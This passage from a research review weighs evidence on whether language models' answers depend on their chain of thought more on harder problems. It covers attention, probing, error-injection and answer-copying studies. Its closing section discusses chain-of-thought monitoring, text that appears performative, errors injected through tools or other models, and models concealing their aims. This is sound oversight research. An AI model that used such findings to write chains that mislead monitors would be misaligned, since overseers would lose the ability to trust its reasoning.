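The two larger models had much larger gaps than the smallest one. The DeepSeek model, which learned from a reasoning model, had the largest gap only on film reviews, although Basu and Chakraborty emphasise its lead. Its average gap over the five tasks is 9.8 points, while Qwen3-8B's is 10.0. Basu and Chakraborty count gaps of at least 7 points as evidence of attention to content, but they chose this threshold from a break in these same results, and several gaps are at or just above it.

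The shuffling experiment that Basu and Chakraborty cite does not support their claim that the 29% share in the 1.5-billion-parameter model is mostly due to position, because the experiment did not include that model. The DeepSeek model it did include had a gap of 7 points on GSM8K, which counts as attention to content by their own threshold.

Shuffling changes only the order of the sentences, so the gap measures only sensitivity to order. A head that attends to the number "25" would still attend to it wherever its sentence moved, and its total attention to the chain might hardly change. A gap of zero therefore does not show that the model ignores the content of the sentences.

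In a separate test, Basu and Chakraborty removed one sentence of the chain at a time and checked whether the answer changed. For Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K, it changed in 55% of cases, although shuffling the chain had made no difference to the model's attention. They also report that Qwen3-8B attends to the content of its chain even when its answer doesn't depend on it. The size of the attention gap is therefore not a reliable sign of whether the answer depends on the chain.

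### Comparing easy and hard problems

To test directly whether answers draw more on the chain of thought when problems are harder, an experiment would compare attention on easy and hard problems while correcting for the length of the chain. None of the experiments described here does this. Zhang and colleagues combined MATH-500 problems of different difficulty levels, and Bogdan and colleagues used only problems of intermediate difficulty for their model.

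Chen and colleagues come closest to a comparison by difficulty. They averaged attention maps for correct solutions to both GSM8K and the harder MATH500. The forward movement was still visible on MATH500, but the band was broader and less regular, which they attribute to longer chains with more reconsideration. The comparison is by eye and between different datasets, and it concerns the shape of the attention rather than how much the answer depends on the chain.

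The shuffling results do not show a rise with difficulty either. The DeepSeek model had its largest gap on film reviews, where one word is often enough to decide the answer, and its smallest on medical questions. But the tasks also differ in subject, format and length, so this is little evidence against the claim that models use chain of thought more on hard problems.

One way to correct for length is to divide the chain's attention share by its share of the available tokens. This works for the evenly spread head, which scores 1 with either a 200-token or a 1,900-token chain. But suppose a head always gives a weight of 0.5 to the one token that states the result, and no other attention to the chain. Its score falls from 0.5/0.67 = 0.75 with the short chain to 0.5/0.95 = 0.53 with the long one, although it attends to the result equally in both. The corrected share therefore understates the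 role of long chains for this head, while the raw share exaggerates it for the evenly spread one.

A better design would compare easy and hard problems on which the same model wrote chains of similar length. Researchers could block attention from the answer to the chain, much as Liu and colleagues blocked attention to the chain's first word, and check whether accuracy falls more on the hard problems. Blocking a connection tests whether the model uses it, which researchers cannot tell from an attention weight.

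The existing attention studies also cover only open models, from 0.6 billion parameters to 32 billion (QwQ-32B), because researchers need access to the weights. They are good evidence that such models can move a result from the chain of thought to the answer, but almost no evidence that this happens more on harder problems. The evidence for that claim comes from experiments that remove, corrupt or cut short the chain and then check the answer.

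## Whether the chain of thought matters more on harder problems

A chain of thought may matter because the model could not reach the answer without it. It may also matter because it influences the answer, so that an error in the chain makes the answer wrong. Both are often true of the same chain, but a model could need its chain and still recover from a mistake in it, or follow a mistake on a question it would have answered correctly without a chain.

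### When the answer becomes readable

If researchers can read a model's answer from its hidden states near the start of the chain, the model probably didn't need the rest of the chain to reach it. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-120B. They tested the models on a corrected version of MMLU, which has four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, and on GPQA-Diamond, which has harder science questions.

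The researchers used three methods to predict the model's eventual answer, whether or not it was correct, at points along each chain. First, they trained a probe on the hidden states up to that point. The probe learned how to weight and combine the hidden states of many tokens, because linear probes on a single token did little better than chance. Second, they cut the chain off and made the model answer immediately. Third, they used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as a monitor. It read the text so far and named an answer only if the text showed that the model had settled on one.

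On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were often right from the beginning, while the monitor needed much more text. On GPQA-Diamond, the accuracy of all three started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues call the MMLU pattern performative because the model keeps writing as if it had not yet reached an answer.

The researchers measured the contrast by comparing how quickly each method's accuracy rose along the chain. If the probe's accuracy rises from 0.8 to 1 and the monitor's from 0.3 to 1, the rises are 0.2 and 0.7, so the difference is 0.5. The table gives the measured differences.

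| Model and questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

This difference measures how much the monitor catches up with the probe, so it would be 0 even if the monitor trailed by 0.3 throughout. DeepSeek-R1's score of 0.012 therefore doesn't show that its text kept pace with its hidden states, and the probe was somewhat ahead on GPQA-Diamond too. For GPT-OSS, the difference on GPQA-Diamond is still about half the difference on MMLU.

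The two sets of questions also differ in kind, since Boppana and colleagues say that MMLU mainly requires recall while GPQA-Diamond requires several steps of reasoning. Prefill may be enough to retrieve a learned fact but not to work through many steps, so the contrast could come from the difference between recall and reasoning rather than from difficulty.

Comparing models of different sizes on the same questions varies the difficulty, because the questions are harder for smaller models. On MMLU, the probe could read the final answer earlier in DeepSeek-R1 than in four smaller models trained on its outputs. For the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance. This supports a role for difficulty, but larger models also store more facts, which matters most on recall questions. A better test would sort recall and reasoning questions separately by the model's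 success rate, then check whether the probe can read the answer only later on the harder questions in each group.

Even on MMLU, the early answer was not always settled. The probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout in only 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses. On one question, about what a line of code prints in Python 3, the probe first favoured the answer that is correct for Python 2, then switched when the chain of thought reached the difference between the versions.

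Part of the chain was unnecessary on the harder questions too. On GPQA-Diamond, the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 once the probe was 80% confident and used the probe's answer. This kept 97% of the original accuracy with half the tokens. On MMLU, a 95% threshold kept the same share of accuracy with 68% fewer tokens.

### Changing one step and making the model continue

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Renee Jia and Di Mu tested whether errors in the chain carry through to the answer. They gave Gemma-2-9B-IT problems from GSM8K, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and kept 7,691 that it solved correctly in at least three steps. They then changed one step that was a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through the chain, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue.

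On GSM8K, the researchers changed a number or an operation in the chain of thought. For example, "She buys 3 more apples. Total = 5 + 3 = 8" became "She buys 7 more apples. Total = 5 + 7 = 12." The model might ignore the change and answer 8, point out that the problem says 3, or continue with 12. On MMLU and BBH, they changed the wording instead, such as by confidently claiming that a wrong option is correct or giving a false reason to rule out the right one.

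Jia and Mu ran the same procedure on two other models. The table shows how often the error carried through to the answer, with each model's accuracy on the original questions in brackets.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

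Jia and Mu conclude that a model's answer comes to depend on its chain of thought as the task gets harder for that model. Their cleanest evidence compares subjects within MMLU, where the question format and the kinds of change made to the chain stay the same. For Gemma, errors carried through to the answer in 7.5% of cases in high-school psychology, where the model's accuracy was 93%, and in 53.7% of cases in global facts. All five kinds of worded change also caused more errors on BBH than on MMLU, by 13 to 24 percentage points.

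The BBH rate is probably too high, because the scoring software marked some correct answers as wrong. Two people labelled 500 of Gemma's continuations and agreed every time on whether an error had carried through, but they rejected 40% of the error labels in a sample of 35 from BBH for this reason. In a small random sample, their rates were 0% on GSM8K, 15% on MMLU and 24% on BBH, so the order of the datasets stayed the same but the gaps shrank. The split between ignoring an error and correcting it is much less reliable. Among the continuations that reached the right answer, the share labelled as ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on the instructions given to the labelling model.

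Accuracy alone doesn't determine how often errors carry through. Llama on GSM8K and Gemma on BBH had similar accuracy (55.3% and 57.9%), but errors carried through less than a third as often for Llama. The difference must come from the kind of task, the kind of change or the model.

The DeepSeek results are the hardest to interpret. Jia and Mu attribute the low rates to training that taught the model to check its work, but they changed steps in the answer section, which comes after the model finishes its main reasoning. If that reasoning stayed in the context, the model could have copied a correct result from it. They also kept only answers with at least four steps, which changed the mix of MMLU questions.

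### Following a hint or needing the calculation

An error could also carry through to the final answer because the model is unsure and treats the changed step as a hint. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.95 and one wrong answer 0.05, odds of 19 to 1. If a hint makes the wrong answer five times as likely relative to the right one, the odds become 19 to 5, and the right answer is still more likely. If the probabilities are instead 0.6 and 0.4, the odds start at 3 to 2, and the same hint changes them to 3 to 10, making the wrong answer more likely. The hint has a larger effect on the harder question, even though neither answer required a calculation in the chain.

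Several of Jia and Mu's results fit this explanation. Global facts tests recall, so the model probably doesn't need a long calculation there, but it had the highest error rate of the 29 MMLU subjects they compared (from only 54 continuations). On a BBH task about sports, errors carried through in 85.1% of cases, though scoring mistakes may have inflated that figure. On MMLU, confident claims about the answer caused errors in 31.0% of cases, while contradicting a factual premise did so in only 8.5%. Llama treated a confident wrong answer inserted into a GSM8K chain as final and wrote nothing more in 97.7% of cases.

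The way they selected problems may add to the effect. They kept only problems that the model had solved, but on a hard dataset more of those solutions are likely to be barely right or lucky guesses, so almost any change to the chain might lead to a wrong answer. Replacing a step with a paraphrase that keeps its meaning would show how often this happens. Putting the same wrong claim in the question instead of the chain would show whether the model follows hints in general.

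Multistep arithmetic, one of the BBH tasks, provides better evidence that the model uses the chain to calculate. Adding 1 to a number in the chain made Gemma's answer wrong in 6.1% of cases on GSM8K and 68.1% on multistep arithmetic. Doubling the number instead gave similar rates. A slightly altered intermediate result is a weak hint about the final answer, so the model seems to have continued calculating from it.

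### How much the difficulty of the task explains

Jia and Mu also tried to separate the effect of difficulty from that of the kind of change. They fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the chance that an error carries through, to 28,584 of Gemma's continuations. They measured how much each variable reduced the deviance, which is larger when predictions are worse.

When they added the kind of change first, it reduced the deviance by 29.4. Difficulty then reduced it by 3,567.0, and the interaction between the two by 13.8. Difficulty's share of the total is therefore

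3,567.0 / (29.4 + 3,567.0 + 13.8) = 98.8%.

The order in which the two variables are added to this sequential calculation makes little difference, even though the first is assigned anything they explain jointly. When difficulty is added first, its share is 96.7% and the share for the kind of change is 2.9%.

The figure is misleading for another reason, which is clear from four of the error rates:

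| Kind of change | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers or operations | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Words | 6.5% | 18.6% |

On multistep arithmetic, the rate is 45.9 percentage points higher for numerical changes than for worded ones. For worded changes, the rate is only 12.1 points higher on multistep arithmetic than on GSM8K. If the effects of task and kind of change were additive, adding those 12.1 points to the 3.9% rate for numerical changes on GSM8K would give 16.0% for numerical changes on multistep arithmetic, but the actual rate is 64.5%. The large rise occurs only when the task is hard arithmetic and the change is numerical.

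The regression attributes most of this rise to difficulty because of how it groups the data. It has four difficulty levels: GSM8K, MMLU, most of BBH, and multistep arithmetic. The top level contains only numerical changes, so the regression cannot compare them with worded changes at that level and attributes the high rate there mainly to difficulty. Numerical changes also make up only about 14% of the continuations, and on two other BBH tasks they caused fewer errors than worded changes did. The estimated effect of difficulty also includes the effect of any other difference between the datasets, such as format, subject or scoring mistakes. The 98.8% figure therefore doesn't show that the kind of change hardly matters.

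The gap on multistep arithmetic may itself suggest that the model's answer depends on its chain of thought. If an unsure model followed any hint, a worded claim should have misled Gemma about as easily as a changed number. However, the figure for multistep arithmetic comes from Jia and Mu's original worded claims, which assert a wrong option letter, and not from the version they rewrote for GSM8K to assert a wrong number. A claim about option B may have had little effect on a problem whose answer is a number.

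Jia and Mu also trained probes on Gemma's hidden states around the changed step. The probes predicted whether an error would carry through with 86.2% accuracy. When distinguishing among three behaviours (ignoring the error, correcting it and following it), they were 75.3% accurate, about 8 points better than always guessing the most common one. An earlier version had reached 99.9% because simple labelling rules made the labels depend on the kind of change, which the probe could detect instead of the behaviour.

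Steering along one probe direction did not change the behaviour, and neither did steering along random directions. Steering along eight directions at once, at the highest strength, corrected 14 of 57 errors. The probes can detect what the model is about to do, but the researchers found no reliable way to control it by adding vectors.

### Copying the stated answer

In many experiments, researchers corrupt a finished chain of thought, give it back to the model and ask for the answer. If corrupting a step lowers accuracy, they infer that the step was important. Garcia (2026) argues in *The Last Word Often Wins* that such tests mostly find where the answer appears in the chain.

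With chains of thought that ended in "The answer is" and a number, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was right 97% of the time on GSM8K problems. Corrupting the first or middle third of the chain did not lower accuracy, but corrupting the last third lowered it to 21%. Garcia then removed only the sentence that stated the answer. After that, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy only from 96% to 92%.

In another test, Garcia varied the reasoning and the final statement separately. The same model was right 95% of the time when the reasoning was corrupted and the final statement was correct, but only 40% of the time when the reasoning was correct and the final statement was wrong. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct does not follow just any hint, though. It followed a wrong answer in 59% of cases when the answer came at the end of the chain, but in only 2% when Garcia moved it to a line above the question.

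The effect was smaller in most of the larger models. In the same kind of test, Qwen2.5-14B followed the wrong statement 6% of the time, and Qwen2.5-32B did so 1% of the time. Size is not the only factor, since Qwen3-14B followed it 48% of the time.

Being able to copy an answer from a finished chain doesn't show that these models had the answer before they wrote the chain. Garcia had Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solve 200 GSM8K problems, cut its chain after each step and asked for the answer. Accuracy was 1.5% before any steps, 2% after one, 14% after two, 27% after three and 56% after the full chain. After the first step, the model could correctly answer only 3.5% of the problems it eventually solved. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, that share was 4.1%, and final accuracy was 49%.

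This is good evidence that small models need to write out their work on GSM8K, although a forced answer may underestimate what the model has already worked out. A model that needs its chain as a whole can still recover from one wrong step. In the cupcake problem, if someone changes "3 cupcakes a minute" to "4", the model can work out the 3 again from the question and continue writing. Jia and Mu call Gemma's GSM8K chains decorative. The low error rate they found means that Gemma recovered from nearly all the changes to those chains, but Gemma may still have needed the chains to answer correctly.

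Studies that corrupt parts of a finished chain of thought are weaker evidence about reasoning than they seemed. If every chain ends with its answer, the last part will look essential even when the model did the important reasoning earlier. Garcia showed this with a procedure based on a 2023 study by Tamera Lanham and others, using different data and models. Without the answer statement, corrupting the middle caused the largest drop, which was only about 6 points.

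The objection applies less directly to experiments that cut the chain after the change and let the model continue, as Jia and Mu did. Early changes caused more errors than late ones (33.5% against 22.5%), the opposite of what a test that mainly detects a final answer statement would find. The objection still applies directly when the changed step states an answer, as some of their worded changes did.

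### What a finished rationale contributes

Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, asked which features of a finished chain help a model answer. One model wrote the chain, and the same model or another read it and gave the answer. Wang and Wei used models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. They scrambled the text in several ways, including shuffling it in three-word blocks to keep some local order.

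The table shows the accuracy of one of the eight model combinations on medical exam questions (MedQA), a harder version of MMLU (MMLU-Pro) and difficult maths problems (MATH-Hard).

| What the model received | MedQA | MMLU-Pro | MATH-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 74.1% | 49.8% | 12.0% |
| All words shuffled | 83.6% | 66.3% | 33.3% |
| Three-word blocks shuffled | 86.6% | 75.9% | 57.8% |
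| Sentences shuffled | 87.5% | 79.2% | 68.8% |
| Original chain | 87.7% | 79.7% | 70.7% |

Sentence order hardly mattered on any of the three. Wang and Wei conclude that a finished chain of thought helps mainly through its words and short phrases, not through the overall sequence of steps.

The chain of thought also helped most on the dataset where the model did worst without it. It raised accuracy by 13.6 points on MedQA, 29.9 on MMLU-Pro and 58.7 on MATH-Hard. These gains differ partly because the model had less room to improve on MedQA. As a share of the questions the model got wrong without a chain, the net gains rise much less steeply, from 53% to 60% to 67%. The datasets again differ in kind as well as difficulty, since MedQA depends heavily on medical knowledge and MATH-Hard on calculation.

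Word order mattered more in maths than in medicine. With its words shuffled, the chain kept about 70% of its benefit on MedQA but only 36% on MATH-Hard. This makes sense if a medical term can point to the right answer by itself, while a number is useful only next to the quantity it describes.

The order of steps may still matter when a model writes a chain of thought. The researchers shuffled the sentences after the writing model had worked out the intermediate results in order, and the reading model could find those results anywhere in the text.

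Wang and Wei also removed sentences that stated the answer, and accuracy on the multiple-choice questions fell by half a point at most. Garcia's smallest model also stayed accurate when the statement was missing and the reasoning was intact. Garcia's other results seem to conflict with Wang and Wei's, but they can be compatible because a model can do without a stated answer and still follow a wrong one. The findings differ for Qwen2.5-7B, whose accuracy on GSM8K fell from 61% to 27% when Garcia replaced the statement with a neutral sentence. Newer models and answer options that help the reader recognise the right conclusion may both contribute to this difference.

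### When the test changes how the model works

All experiments that alter a chain of thought assume that the model treats the altered chain as it would treat its own. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) give evidence against this assumption in *Schrödinger's CoT*. In a simple task, GPT-OSS-20B added pairs of three-digit numbers by writing out partial sums, such as "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546".

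The researchers changed a number in one step, for example from 511 to 611, and checked whether the model's next result changed to match. On average, it did so only 39.3% of the time. This doesn't show that the model usually ignores the numbers it writes, because when the researchers let it continue freely, it explicitly corrected the error in 44 of the 60 continuations they examined (73%) and carried it through to the answer in only two.

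Kang and colleagues suspected that the model detects the error and then attends less to the changed number. To test this, they recorded attention patterns from 20 other, unaltered addition problems and forced the model to use those patterns on the altered chains. The result of the second partial sum matched the changed number in 73.3% of cases, compared with 21.1% when the model used its own attention patterns.

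Forcing an attention pattern on the model is unnatural, so as a control the researchers also used patterns from other problems that did contain a changed number. The result then matched in only 14.7% of cases, which is good evidence that the difference comes from the pattern and not simply from fixing attention in place. In an undisturbed chain, the model probably relies on its partial sums more than a test with altered text suggests. The effect was weaker at most other steps, and the task covers only a narrow kind of arithmetic.

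The same process could produce the rise with difficulty that Jia and Mu found. Suppose a model normally relies on its chain equally on easy and hard problems but detects errors better on the easy ones. It would then avoid most of the altered steps on easy problems but follow them on hard ones, so its error rate would rise with difficulty.

To separate the two explanations, researchers could repeat the frozen-attention test on easy and hard problems of the same kind. If the error rates became similar, most of the original difference would come from error detection. If hard problems still had higher rates, that would be stronger evidence that the model relies more on the chain to solve them. Kang and colleagues, citing work by Scott Emmons and others, accept that chains are likely to matter more on harder tasks, but expect that interventions can still change how a model works on those tasks.

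### Reading the chain to monitor a model

Some developers hope to detect errors or harmful intentions by having a person or another model read the chain of thought. Jia and Mu argue that this approach has a structural problem, because the model ignores its chain on easy tasks, so the text carries no useful signal, and on hard tasks it follows errors in the chain before anyone can intervene.

Both parts of this argument are too strong. A model that recovers from an inserted error may still have written a chain that accurately describes its work, and Garcia's GSM8K results suggest that small models need chains even on fairly easy problems. On hard tasks, if the answer leads to an action, such as running code, the developer can hold the action until a monitor has read the whole chain, so the monitor doesn't have to catch an error as the model writes it.

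Results from Boppana and colleagues show that, on questions like those in MMLU, a probe can read a model's answer from its hidden states long before the text commits to one. Text that still weighs the options is therefore weak evidence that the model is undecided. Expressions of doubt do carry some information, because steps in which DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered, backtracked or had a sudden realisation were less than half as common in responses where the probe was confident throughout. Developers with access to the hidden states can use a probe to supplement a monitor that reads the chain of thought.

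Inserted errors are a more immediate risk for systems that combine several sources of text. A model may receive a wrong step from a search result, a software tool or another model, much as in the experiments with altered chains. Gemma and Llama were more likely to adopt such errors on tasks they found hard, whether because they needed the step or because they were unsure. Developers should check outside material most carefully on tasks where the model often fails. When one model passes a finished chain to another, developers can also remove the stated conclusion and see whether the second model still reaches it.

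Researchers have to measure how far a monitor can rely on the chain of thought for each model and task. Jia and Mu tested models with at most 9 billion parameters, and Garcia found that the tendency to copy a wrong conclusion almost disappeared in one 32-billion-parameter model. These experiments also concern mistakes on test questions with known answers. A model that tried to conceal its aims might write a very different chain, and none of the experiments tested whether a reader would notice.
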